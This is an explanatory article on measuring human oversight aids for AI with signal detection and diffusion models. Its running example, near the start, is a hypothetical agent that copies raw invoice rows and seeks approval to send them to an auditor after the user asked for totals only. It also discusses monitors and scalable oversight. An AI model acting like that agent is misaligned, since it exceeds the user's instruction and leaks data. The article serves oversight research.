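# Using response time models to measure how well aids help people oversee AI

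## Why accuracy and review time do not show what an oversight aid does

An oversight aid is something shown to a human reviewer that is meant to help them judge an AI system's output or action, such as an explanation of the answer, a critique by a second model, a recommendation to accept or reject, a log of what the system did, or an alert from a monitor. Researchers usually test an aid by comparing reviewers who have it with reviewers who do not, and report how often each group decides correctly and how long a decision takes. Both measures matter because mistakes can cause harm and reviewers are scarce, but they are weak evidence of how the aid changed the reviewer's judgement. Researchers can investigate that change with response time models, which come from cognitive psychology and use each choice together with the time it took.

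### The reviewer's task

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. A human reviewer must approve or deny the request. This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which compared several designs for the approval screen. The simplest screen shows a short description of the action, and nothing in it looks wrong. A fuller screen adds the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The reviewer should deny the request, and can see why from the log if they find the step where the agent copied the raw rows.

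Overseeing an AI system gets harder when the system knows more than the person checking it. Scalable oversight methods aim to let weaker judges, including people, reliably evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of scalable oversight. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A common framing, set out in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), pairs a powerful model that nobody fully trusts with a weaker, trusted judge. The judge needs a way to use the model's abilities without simply believing it. In debate, for example, two copies of the model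 argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them.

Most of these protocols break a hard question into easier pieces and assume that one person can judge each piece correctly, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out. So even an elaborate scheme depends on people making single decisions like the one about the invoice file. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. Reviewing time is also limited. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents now carry out chains of actions too long for people to approve every step, so human decisions have to be reserved for chosen points.

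### Three changes that look alike in the averages

Reviewers with the log might deny more of the bad requests than reviewers without it for several reasons. The most obvious is that they have better information, because they read the log's line about raw rows. But a long log might also make them more cautious, by making the decision feel serious, so that they reread the same short description and want more evidence before deciding. An aid can also make people less cautious, if a tidy summary makes a glance feel sufficient. Or a red banner on the screen might bias reviewers toward denying any request, good or bad, which helps when the request is bad. The diffusion model, the response time model most used for choices between two options, has separate quantities for information, caution and bias, while an accuracy score and an average time mix them together.

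A reviewer's caution affects both average accuracy and average review time. Evidence about an item is noisy. One line of a log can look suspicious by chance, and reading further lines helps to correct that impression. A reviewer who reads more of the same material therefore makes fewer errors but takes longer, which is called the speed-accuracy trade-off. In an idealised case, where every minute of reading brings an independent piece of evidence of equal quality, the ability to tell flawed items from sound ones grows with the square root of the time spent, so it is twice as great after four minutes as after one.

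A common result is that reviewers with the aid are faster and no more accurate, which has several possible explanations. The aid may have given them better information, which they used to finish sooner. They may have become careless, with a modest gain in information making up for it. They may have copied a recommendation, which is quick and does not reduce accuracy as long as the aid is about as accurate as they are. Or the new layout may have saved them time searching the screen without changing their judgement. An organisation would want to keep an aid that informs people and would worry about one that people copy, yet both can produce the same average accuracy and review time.

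When an aid makes reviewers slower and more accurate, the reason is also unclear. The aid may contain useful material that takes time to read, or it may have made reviewers more careful with the information they already had. In the second case, an instruction to take their time might work as well and cost less. Even when reviewers become faster and more accurate, they may be copying the aid. If it is right on 90% of the test items, a reviewer who always follows it scores 90%, spending a second or two on each.

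How much copying matters depends on how often the aid is wrong, and an overall average does not show this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on low-confidence questions in which people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points above baseline on questions the AI had answered correctly. On the others it rose 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants questioned a model that was right about 75% of the time, and some of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong.

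### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, an older tool from psychology, deals with part of the problem. It treats the reviewer as a detector of flawed items. A hit is a flawed item that the reviewer rejects, and a false alarm is a sound item that the reviewer rejects. Write H for the share of flawed items rejected, F for the share of sound items rejected, and z for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve (z of 0.5 is 0, z of 0.84 is about 1). Then:

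d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d', measures how different flawed and sound items look to the reviewer, and is 0 when the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a flaw the reviewer needs before rejecting an item. It is 0 when the reviewer favors neither response, positive when they are reluctant to reject, and negative when they are inclined to reject.

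The table gives an invented example with 50 flawed and 50 sound items. The last column applies the same hit and false alarm rates to a workload where one item in ten is flawed, which is probably closer to ordinary use.

| | Flawed items rejected | Sound items rejected | Accuracy | d' | c | Accuracy if 1 in 10 is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
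| Aid A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Aid B | 25 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 68% | 1.08 | 0.54 | 82% |

Aid B barely changes people's sensitivity but makes them more willing to approve items. In the balanced test, missed flaws rise from 15 to 25, but accuracy falls by only two points, which makes the aid look harmless. In the realistic workload, aid B has higher accuracy than aid A, even though people using it approve half the flawed items.

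*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) found a shift of this kind in real data, though with AI rather than human overseers. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with an account of how they had been checked, and these accounts varied in how elaborate they were. When the evidence had no label saying which restaurant it described, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the most elaborate one. Sensitivity did not fall (d' went from 2.42 to 2.68). The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, so the overseers had become more suspicious, and they wrongly rejected 60% of the correct recommendations, up from 39%. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that they had got worse at spotting errors.

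A lean is not always a fault. For the point at which a reviewer should start rejecting, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule: reject when the evidence is at least β times likelier to come from a flawed item than from a sound one, where

β = [P(sound) / P(flawed)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

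With one flawed item in ten and equal stakes, β is 9, and a reviewer with a d' of about 1 would do best to approve nearly everything. Nobody sets up a review process to get that result, which suggests that the stakes are seldom equal. If catching a flaw matters nine times as much, β falls to 1 and the best criterion is neutral. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best response to a system that raises alerts is to use two criteria, a looser one when there is an alert and a stricter one when there is none. A reviewer who flags items more readily after an informative alert may therefore be using the alert properly.

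When a reviewer catches every flaw in a small set, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so d' can't be calculated directly. Analysts therefore add half a count to the hits and one to the number of flawed items. Five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, so the estimate depends a good deal on the number of items. A more serious problem for research on aids is that analysts can mistake deference to the aid for sensitivity, unless they look separately at the reviews in which the aid was right and those in which it was wrong. For example, a reviewer who blindly copied a recommendation that was right on 80% of the flawed items and 80% of the sound ones would produce exactly the row for aid A in the table.

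### Oversight as the detection of errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing human oversight as a whole in terms of sensitivity and response bias. Laws and guidelines ask for oversight that reliably reduces risk. Langer and colleagues argue that this depends on people reliably detecting errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sensitivity is how well the overseer detects errors, and response bias is the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either. The distinction is useful in practice because a reviewer who cannot see the flaws needs better evidence or training, while one who sees them and lets them pass may need different instructions or incentives.

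The proposal depends on knowing which outputs are flawed, and Langer and colleagues accept that somebody must first choose a standard for unfairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider might set minimum selection rates for minority groups as the test of fairness, but it is unclear whether that test would bind an overseer at the company using the system. Two parties who disagree about which outputs are flawed will compute different values of d' from the same decisions. Experiments avoid this problem by using items with known answers.

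Many oversight studies still report accuracy alone. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI whose accuracy fell steadily from 90% in the first block to 0% in the last. Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to give their own classification before seeing the advice, but in the last block they were less accurate than the others, at 52% against 65%. Their unassisted first answers had not become less accurate, so the advice evidently made their final answers worse. The study measured accuracy, confidence and trust, which do not show whether people listened less carefully the second time or heard the same thing and followed the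 advice anyway.

In scalable oversight, the forum essay *Can we trust the judge* proposes measuring d' for the human judges of AI debates, treating each claim in a debate as a separate trial, but it presents no data.

### Benk and Miller's experiment

The most direct test of what accuracy can hide is an experiment from March 2026. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, recruited 320 people in the UK and kept 290 after exclusions. Participants saw sets of 16 words from a puzzle collection full of misleading cues and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI help consisted of outputs that GPT-4 had generated in advance, which the researchers calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Each person did ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without, in one of five conditions:

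- no AI assistance (the control group);
- a yes-or-no recommendation;
- a recommendation with an explanation and cues about uncertainty;
- a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations;
- a "hypothesis-driven" design, in which people explored the evidence and its uncertainty and got no recommendation.

Neither overall accuracy, scored with a measure that takes account of stated probabilities, nor sensitivity (d') differed significantly between conditions, but the criterion (c) did. Compared with the control group, c was lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, 0.34 with a recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 with a recommendation and exploration tools. It was only 0.09 lower in the hypothesis-driven group, which was not a significant difference. People given a plain or an explained recommendation also lowered their criterion between training and test, while the control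 and hypothesis-driven groups did not. Knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion, so the more knowledgeable participants shifted as well.

A hit in this experiment means finding a theme that is present, so the hit rate does not measure how well people catch the AI's errors. A lower c means that people said "yes, the theme is present" on less evidence, which is different from trusting the AI more. The baseline criterion was 1.16, a strong reluctance to say yes, so a move toward zero could be either a correction or a bias, depending on how common the themes were and how serious each kind of mistake is. Ten trials per phase also give only a rough estimate of each person's d', and the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the groups were equally sensitive.

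People given a plain recommendation decided fastest of the five groups, taking 28.9 seconds on average, and those in the hypothesis-driven group decided slowest, taking 48.5 seconds. Sensitivity improved from training to test in every condition, and most in the hypothesis-driven one. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation discourages the effort people need to sharpen their own judgement. That may be right, but the recommendation might instead have supplied useful evidence quickly, so that people reached a similar d' in 60% of the time. Some people may have just copied the recommendation. Following advice that is right on 70% of items of each kind gives a d' of 1.05 without any thought. People in the hypothesis-driven group also presumably spent part of their extra 20 seconds using the exploration tools.

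Signal detection analysis cannot distinguish between these accounts, because d' and c are calculated only from counts of choices. Doubling every response time would change neither. Under the square-root rule, a reviewer who reaches a d' of 1 after one minute could reach 2 with an aid that doubles the d' they reach in a minute, or with one that merely keeps them reading for four minutes. For a thousand items, the first would take roughly 17 hours and the second 67. Reporting average time alongside d' would reveal the difference in this made-up case, where reviewers spend all their time weighing evidence at a known rate. With real reviewers, the rate is unknown, and so is how much of each response time they spent reading the screen, weighing the evidence or waiting to feel sure. Estimating these quantities requires a model of how evidence builds up until a person decides.

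## How the diffusion model separates information, caution and bias

Psychologists usually picture the build-up of evidence as a running total that moves up and down until it reaches a limit and triggers a choice. Models with this structure are called evidence-accumulation models. In the diffusion model, a single total moves between two boundaries, one for each option. Roger Ratcliff proposed it in 1978 in a theory of memory retrieval. Similar random-walk models dated from around 1960, but the early ones implied that errors take exactly as long as correct answers, which experiments almost always contradicted. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews how later work dealt with that problem and how researchers have used the model to study ageing, depression and the firing of neurons.

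### One simulated review

Suppose that, for the earlier reviewer who must approve or deny an agent's request to send a file to an auditor, the running total starts at 5. The reviewer denies the request if the total reaches 10 and approves it if the total reaches 0. The request is a bad one and the log shows why, so the total rises by 0.1 a second on average. It also moves at random, with a standard deviation of 1 each second, ten times the average rise.

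In one run of this simulation, the total drops at first and is 3.1 after eight seconds, closer to approval than at the start. It then recovers and passes 10 after 27 seconds, and the reviewer denies the request. Finding the log on the screen and clicking the button take another three seconds, so the response time is 30 seconds. In a second run with the same settings, a series of unlucky steps takes the total to 0 after 14 seconds, and the reviewer approves a request they should have denied. The two runs differ only in their noise, which includes lapses of attention and lines of the log that look suspicious by chance. Over many runs, with steps much shorter than a second, 73% end in the right decision and the average decision takes 23 seconds, not counting the extra three.

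These times suit the example but fall outside the range the model is usually used for. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using it only for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. In *Modeling response times for two-choice decisions*, Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) suspected that when decisions take much longer, people make several attempts at them.

### The equation and its parameters

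Over a very short time dt, the running total x changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

where dW is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance dt. The first term is the steady movement and the second is the noise. Without boundaries, the total would move by vt on average in t seconds, with a standard deviation of s√t. The ratio of the two grows with √t, which is the square-root rule for reading time.

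The table lists the main parameters. The effects in the last column mostly follow Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*.

| Parameter | Meaning | What an increase does |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate, v | Average speed toward one boundary, relative to the noise | Decisions become faster and more accurate |
| Caution, a | Distance between the boundaries | Decisions become slower and more accurate |
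| Starting bias, z | Where the total begins, with a/2 as the neutral point | The nearer answer becomes more frequent and quicker |
| Drift bias | A constant push toward one answer, added on every item | That answer becomes more frequent among fast and slow decisions alike |
| Non-decision time, t₀ | Time for first orientation and for making the response | Every response takes longer by the same amount, and choices stay the same |

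The drift rate, v, is the model's measure of information quality, but it depends on both the item and the reviewer. It rises when a log is clearer or when a reviewer pays closer attention to the same log. Boag and colleagues point out that researchers can measure either influence by holding the other constant. In a comparison of aids, the items stay the same, so a higher v means that reviewers got more information per second, whether because the aid contained better material or because it held their attention.

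Evidence has no natural unit, so analysts have to choose one. Doubling v, s, a and z together would leave every choice and response time the same, because the total evidence would swing twice as widely between boundaries twice as far apart. Choices and times therefore cannot determine all four values, so analysts usually fix the noise, s. *Semantic influences on object detection* explains that setting s = 1 makes the drift rate a signal-to-noise ratio. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) notes that many papers use s = 0.1. Readers have to multiply those papers' values of v and a by ten to compare them with the ones here.

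This convention can mislead someone studying an aid. Suppose the aid removes clutter and so halves the noise in what people read, while the steady part of the evidence and the distance between the boundaries stay the same. An analyst who sets s to 1 with and without the aid will find that both v and a have doubled. The change in v is a fair description, because the signal-to-noise ratio has doubled. But the reviewers have not raised their standards, and a has doubled only because the fitted model expresses the distance between the boundaries in units of noise.

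### What the model predicts

With s = 1 and a start halfway between the boundaries, the predictions are short:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

mean decision time = (a / 2v)(2P − 1), where P is P(correct)

The first formula converts the log odds of being right into a probability. If flawed and sound items are equally common and push the total in opposite directions at the same speed, each unit of movement toward an answer adds 2v to the log odds that the answer is right. Each boundary is a/2 from the midpoint, so a reviewer who stops at one has log odds of av of being right.

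The second formula is the average distance the total moves toward the right answer, divided by its average speed, v. The total finishes a/2 nearer the right answer with probability P and a/2 nearer the wrong one with probability 1 − P, so the average distance is (a/2)(2P − 1).

Srivastava and colleagues give the general results for a start at any point. In the notation used here, they are

P(upper boundary) = (1 − exp(−2vz)) / (1 − exp(−2va))

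mean decision time = (aP − z) / v, where P is P(upper boundary)

A long review doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer is learning much. If an item offers no useful evidence, v is 0, the chance of reaching the upper boundary is z/a, and the mean decision time is z(a − z). With a = 10 and a neutral start, the mean is 25 seconds, only slightly longer than the 23 seconds for the simulated reviewer, who had some useful evidence.

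### Three aids with different effects

The next table is an invented example. The simulated reviewer is the baseline, and three aids change the drift rate, the caution or both.

| | Drift rate, v | Caution, a | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.10 | 10 | 73% | 23 s |
| Aid A | 0.15 | 10 | 82% | 21 s |
| Aid B | 0.10 | 15 | 82% | 48 s |
| Aid C | 0.15 | 6.67 | 73% | 10 s |

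An experiment that reported only accuracy would rank aids A and B equal, because accuracy depends only on the product of a and v, which is 1.5 in both rows. Aid A makes each second of reading 50% more informative. With aid B, people learn no faster but gather 50% more evidence before deciding, and they need more than twice the time.

Decision time alone would not reveal what aid A does either. The aid raises the drift rate by 50% but shortens the average decision by only two seconds, because reviewers use nearly all of the gain to be more accurate rather than faster.

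Aid C leaves accuracy at 73% and cuts review time by more than half. Reviewers are less cautious with it, but they also get more information per second, as much as people with aid A. If people with no aid lowered their caution to the same level, 6.67, they would also decide in about 11 seconds but would be right only 66% of the time. A manager who saw only accuracy and review time might miss this and conclude that the aid is worthless or that reviewers have stopped reading. If the organisation cares more about missed flaws than about time, it can keep aid C and ask reviewers to be more cautious, which would produce the results shown in the table for aid A.

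Research on ageing includes a real case that resembles aid B. Older adults respond more slowly than younger ones on tasks such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* (Parker and Ramsey, 2023) describes how researchers fitted an evidence-accumulation model and found that older people were more cautious, meaning they waited for more evidence before answering. Some researchers had attributed the slowness to a decline in mental ability. Boag and colleagues add that one of the studies also found longer non-decision times in older people, so caution may not account for all of the slowness.

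The labels "information" and "caution" rest on experiments that tried to change one and leave the other alone. Ratcliff and Rouder varied the difficulty of a task and the instructions to be fast or accurate, and found that difficulty changed only the drift rate and instructions changed only the boundaries. But Boag and colleagues describe a later study by Babette Rae and colleagues (2014), since replicated by other groups, in which time pressure changed the rate of accumulation as well as the threshold. Instructions about speed sometimes change the non-decision time too. If an aid makes people feel hurried, some of the difference in drift rate may come from the hurry rather than the content of the aid.

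### Starting bias and drift bias

So far the two boundaries have stood for a correct and an incorrect answer. To study bias, the analyst has to let them stand for the two responses instead, with "reject" as the upper boundary and "approve" as the lower one. The total then moves up at 0.10 a second for flawed items and down at the same speed for sound ones.

A red banner might make a reviewer lean toward rejection before they see the item. In the model, this is a starting bias, so the total begins at 7 instead of 5 and the evidence then has its usual effect. Or the reviewer might start neutral but read every ambiguous line as slightly more suspicious than it is. This is a drift bias, a constant added to the drift on both flawed and sound items. The table compares a starting point of 7 with a drift bias of 0.091, in another invented example with a = 10.

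| | No bias | Starting bias | Drift bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed items rejected | 73% | 87% | 87% |
| Sound items rejected | 27% | 48% | 48% |
| Mean decision time, flawed item rejected | 23 s | 15 s | 19 s |
| Mean decision time, flawed item approved | 23 s | 28 s | 19 s |
| Mean decision time, sound item rejected | 23 s | 15 s | 25 s |
| Mean decision time, sound item approved | 23 s | 28 s | 25 s |

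The starting bias and the drift bias produce exactly the same rejection rates. When the two kinds of item have equal and opposite drifts, every starting bias has a drift bias that yields the same two rates. Signal detection analysis therefore gives the same criterion for both, about −0.54, but the response times differ. Under the starting bias, rejections are quick and approvals slow for both kinds of item. Under the drift bias, response time depends on the item and not on the response, and decisions about sound items are slow because the bias almost cancels the evidence.

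The two biases differ even more clearly in their effects on fast and slow decisions. A head start of two units matters a great deal in a short review, but in a long one random movement erases the effect of where the total began. Under the starting bias, nearly all of the very fastest decisions are therefore rejections, while among the very slowest the rejection rates fall back to the unbiased 73% and 27%. A drift bias acts throughout the review, and in the basic model the rates stay at 87% and 48% at every response time.

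The kind of bias affects what an organisation should do. Suppose it asks reviewers to be twice as careful, so that *a* rises from 10 to 20. If the head start stays at two units, the share of sound items that they wrongly reject falls from 48% to 19%. With the drift bias, it falls only to 46%, because reviewers who read for longer keep misreading in the same direction.

Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, compared fast and slow responses in this way using real data. People who make a long series of judgements about faint sights or sounds often tend to repeat their last answer, or to avoid it. Earlier theories attributed this to a shifted starting point. Urai and colleagues sorted the responses from six experiments into fifths by response time and measured the share of choices in each fifth that followed the person's usual tendency.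 The tendency appeared in slow responses as well as fast ones, and only models with a drift bias could reproduce it. Differences between people in how often they repeated answers also correlated with the drift bias and not with the starting point. The starting point also shifted slightly, mostly toward switching answers, so both kinds of bias can be present at once. The tasks were simple perceptual ones, but the results show that the obvious guess about the source of a bias can be wrong, and that the choices alone would not have revealed the mistake.

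An analyst can lose the distinction by pooling flawed and sound items and coding each response only as correct or incorrect. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* explains that a drift bias then seems to be random variation in drift from trial to trial, because the drift rate toward the correct answer is high for half the items and low for the other half. In the table above, correct and incorrect decisions under the drift bias take equally long within each kind of item. After pooling, correct decisions average 21.5 seconds and errors average 23.8. Someone who saw only the pooled figures would miss the bias and might conclude that some items were harder than others.

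### Response time distributions and variability between trials

Suppose an experimenter reports only the rejection rates for flawed and sound items and the average response time for each. The model has five unknowns (v, a, z, the drift bias and the non-decision time), so many combinations of values would fit these four numbers. Fitting programs use the full distributions of response times, kept separate for the two responses, because they provide the missing constraints.

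In the model, as in most experiments, most response times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones. Ratcliff and McKoon compare the time by which a person has made 10% of their responses with the time by which they have made 90%. A lower drift rate typically increases the 90% time about four times as much as the 10% time, and wider boundaries increase it about twice as much. Moving the starting point changes both times considerably, while a drift bias mainly changes the slow tail. In one of their experiments, 15 students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Harder displays increased the 90% time by up to 300 milliseconds and the 10% time by less than 40, as the model predicts for a lower drift rate.

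A longer non-decision time shifts the whole distribution of response times without changing its shape. If an aid comes in a panel that takes five seconds to open, even the quickest responses take five seconds longer. An analyst who looks only at the average could mistake this delay for caution.

The basic model has the same flaw as its predecessors. With a neutral starting point and a fixed drift rate, errors take as long as correct answers. In real data, errors are usually slower when the task is hard or people are trying to be accurate, and usually faster when the task is easy or people are in a hurry. In 1978 Ratcliff addressed this by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate the idea with two equally common types of trial. Responses take 400 milliseconds on easy trials, where 5% are wrong, and 600 milliseconds on hard trials, where 20% are wrong.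 Most errors come from the slower, hard trials, so errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers about 490.

Fast errors, by contrast, appear when the starting point varies from trial to trial, as Donald Laming showed in 1968. If the total begins near the wrong boundary, it is more likely to end there and gets there sooner. Ratcliff and colleagues later found that the two sources of variation together could reproduce fast errors under some conditions and slow errors under others within one experiment. The extended model also lets the non-decision time vary, which mostly affects the fast end of the response time distribution.

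Boag and colleagues warn that estimates of these variability parameters are less reliable than estimates of the others, and that analysts often fix them at zero unless the data require them. In a study of oversight, some of the variation in drift comes from whether the aid's recommendation is right. The recommendation speeds the total toward the correct answer when it is right and toward the incorrect answer when it is wrong. An analyst who gives all the trials one average drift rate will treat this effect as random variation, even though it is what the study should measure.

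### The linear ballistic accumulator

The standard diffusion model has a single total moving between two boundaries, so it does not fit reviews with three possible answers, such as approving, denying or escalating a request. Race models handle these reviews by giving each answer its own total. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) proposed a particularly simple race model, the linear ballistic accumulator.

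1. Each answer has an accumulator, which begins the trial at a random level k between 0 and A.
2. Each accumulator gets a rate d for that trial, drawn from a normal distribution. The average rate differs between accumulators.
3. Each total then climbs in a straight line, with no noise along the way, and reaches the threshold b after (b − k)/d.
4. The first accumulator to reach the threshold determines the answer, and the response time is its climbing time plus the non-decision time.

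Suppose the threshold is 10. On one trial, the "deny" accumulator starts at 1 and climbs at 0.30 a second, while "approve" starts at 3 and climbs at 0.20. "Deny" would take 30 seconds to reach the threshold and "approve" 35, so the reviewer denies the request after 30 seconds. On the next trial, the rate drawn for "deny" is 0.25 and "approve" starts at 5, with the other values unchanged. "Deny" would now take 36 seconds and "approve" 25, so the reviewer approves the request after 25 seconds.

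The gap between the threshold and the starting levels represents caution. If the threshold, b, is at or near the highest possible starting level, A, a total that happens to start high reaches it almost at once, whether or not its answer is correct, so errors are fast. If b is far above A, the starting levels matter little. Most errors then come from trials on which the correct answer had an unusually low rate, and these errors are slow. Brown and Heathcote tested this on Ratcliff and Rouder's experiment, in which three people judged patches as bright or dark about 8,000 times each. Errors were slow when people were told to be accurate and fast when they were told to be quick, a reversal that some earlier models could not reproduce. The linear ballistic accumulator reproduced it for all three people, with as many free parameters as the diffusion model.

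A two-option race has two average rates where the diffusion model has one. The matching rate belongs to the answer that is correct for the item and the mismatching rate to the other. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, combine them in two ways:

quality = matching rate − mismatching rate

urgency = matching rate + mismatching rate

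Quality is how well the person distinguishes the two answers, and it corresponds roughly to the drift rate in the diffusion model. Urgency is the overall pace, whichever answer is right, and Strickland and colleagues connect it with arousal, effort and the intensity of attention. In an invented example, the rates without an aid are 1.2 and 0.8, which gives a quality of 0.4 and an urgency of 2.0. An aid that changes the rates to 1.4 and 0.6 doubles the quality without changing the urgency. A second aid that changes them to 1.5 and 1.1 raises the urgency to 2.6 but leaves the quality at 0.4. People using the second aid would take about a fifth less time to decide, with no gain in accuracy. The basic diffusion model has no parameter for overall pace, so this change would probably appear as reduced caution.

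Strickland and colleagues use these measures to study people who do a routine task while watching for a rare event that needs a different response. A reviewer who checks ordinary requests and must also catch an occasional serious violation is in a similar position. People usually respond more slowly to the routine items when they are also watching for something else, and a leading explanation was that watching uses up mental capacity. If so, quality or urgency should fall on the routine items. This happens in some experiments, mostly demanding ones such as simulated air traffic control. In others, the thresholds rise instead, as if people were leaving themselves time to notice the rare event.

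Race models have the same scaling problem as the diffusion model, and one common solution makes urgency impossible to measure. In their two-choice fits, Brown and Heathcote set the two average rates to add up to 1, so urgency, which is the sum of the two rates, is 1 in every condition. Researchers who want to test whether an aid changes urgency have to fix a different parameter, such as the variability of the rates.

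### Choosing between the two models

A race model is the natural choice for three or more answers. It can also suit a choice between two answers when evidence for one is not evidence against the other. For example, a judge comparing two AI debaters' cases may find both strong or both weak. The diffusion model uses the difference in evidence, so two equally strong cases and two equally weak ones both give a drift rate of zero. In a race model, two strong cases make both totals climb fast, so the judge decides quickly. The diffusion model is a better fit for a single yes-or-no question about one output, where each sign of a flaw counts directly against approval, and it has fewer rates to estimate.

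The models also differ in how much extra time can improve accuracy. In the basic diffusion model, a sufficiently cautious reviewer is almost always right. The baseline reviewer from the earlier example would reach 95% accuracy with a caution of 30, taking 136 seconds on average. In the linear ballistic accumulator, accuracy has a ceiling because even with a very high threshold, the wrong answer wins whenever it draws the higher rate. With average rates of 1.2 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, accuracy cannot rise much above 76%. A ceiling may be more realistic for a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to find the error in an AI system's proof, however many times they read it. The diffusion model also has a ceiling if its drift rate varies between trials, because on some items the drift will be toward the wrong answer.

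The diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator often lead to the same conclusions from the same data, according to Boag and colleagues. *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* (Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues, 2014) reports an exception for caution. Participants judged moving dots in timed blocks and tried to earn as many rewards as possible, so on the hardest displays, where nobody could do much better than chance, the best policy was to guess fast and move on. Fits of the diffusion model indicated that people were least cautious on those displays, consistent with that policy, whereas a fit of the linear ballistic accumulator indicated that they were more cautious there. Goldfarb and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the linear ballistic accumulator's lack of noise within trials and its rule that the threshold cannot lie below the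 highest starting level. Before claiming that an aid has made reviewers careless, a researcher should therefore fit both models and be wary of the claim if only one supports it.

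## Defining the efficiency of an aid

An aid can be efficient in one sense but not in another. A researcher comparing two critique formats may want to know which gives reviewers more information per second, while a review team's manager wants to know how many hours the aid would save. Someone redesigning the screen may want to know how much of the aid's information reviewers leave unused. Each question needs its own measure, and every measure is misleading in some cases.

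### Gain in drift rate

The drift rate measures how fast useful information arrives, so the most direct test of an aid is how much it raises the drift rate. The aid will sometimes be wrong, so the analyst estimates the drift toward the correct answer separately for aid-correct and aid-wrong trials, then weights the two by how often the aid is right in real use:

gain = r × v(aid correct) + (1 − r) × v(aid wrong) − v(no aid)

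Here r is the aid's reliability, the share of items on which it points to the right answer.

In an invented example, a monitor recommends approving or denying each request and is right 90% of the time. The reviewers' caution is always 10. When the monitor is wrong, the reviewers' drift rate is negative, which means the evidence moves toward the wrong answer on average.

| | Drift rate | Correct |
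|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.10 | 73% |
| Aid-correct trials | 0.20 | 88% |
| Aid-wrong trials | −0.05 | 38% |
| All aided trials, at 90% reliability | 0.175 | 83% |

The gain is 0.075, an improvement of 75%, and overall accuracy rises by ten percentage points. But on the items that the monitor gets wrong, reviewers' accuracy falls from 73% to 38%. If those items include dangerous actions that the monitor missed, the reviewer was the last check on them, and the aid has roughly halved the chance of catching them. The average barely reflects this because such items are rare. An analyst should report both aided drift rates as well as the average, and compare each with the unaided drift rate on the same items, since an aid may fail mostly on items that are hard for people too.

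This kind of harm occurs in real data. Computer-aided detection software marks places on a medical image that may show cancer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people's sensitivity (d') was highest with correct prompts from the software, lower with no prompts, and lowest with incorrect prompts.

The weighting also matters. If an experimenter made the monitor wrong on half the trials, to collect more data on those trials, the unweighted average would be 0.075 and the aid would seem harmful. In this example the gain is positive only if the monitor is right more than 60% of the time. Reweighting the results to 90% monitor accuracy corrects the average, but it assumes that reviewers treat a monitor that is often wrong the same way as one that is usually right.

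### Time to reach a fixed accuracy

A gain of 0.075 in drift rate is hard to put into a budget. To turn it into hours, a manager can choose a required accuracy, P, and ask how long reviewers would need to reach it. The formulas for accuracy and decision time in the previous section give the answer. Being right with probability P takes log odds of L = ln(P/(1 − P)), so caution has to be L/v. Substituting this for *a* in the formula for mean decision time gives

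T = L(2P − 1) / (2v²)

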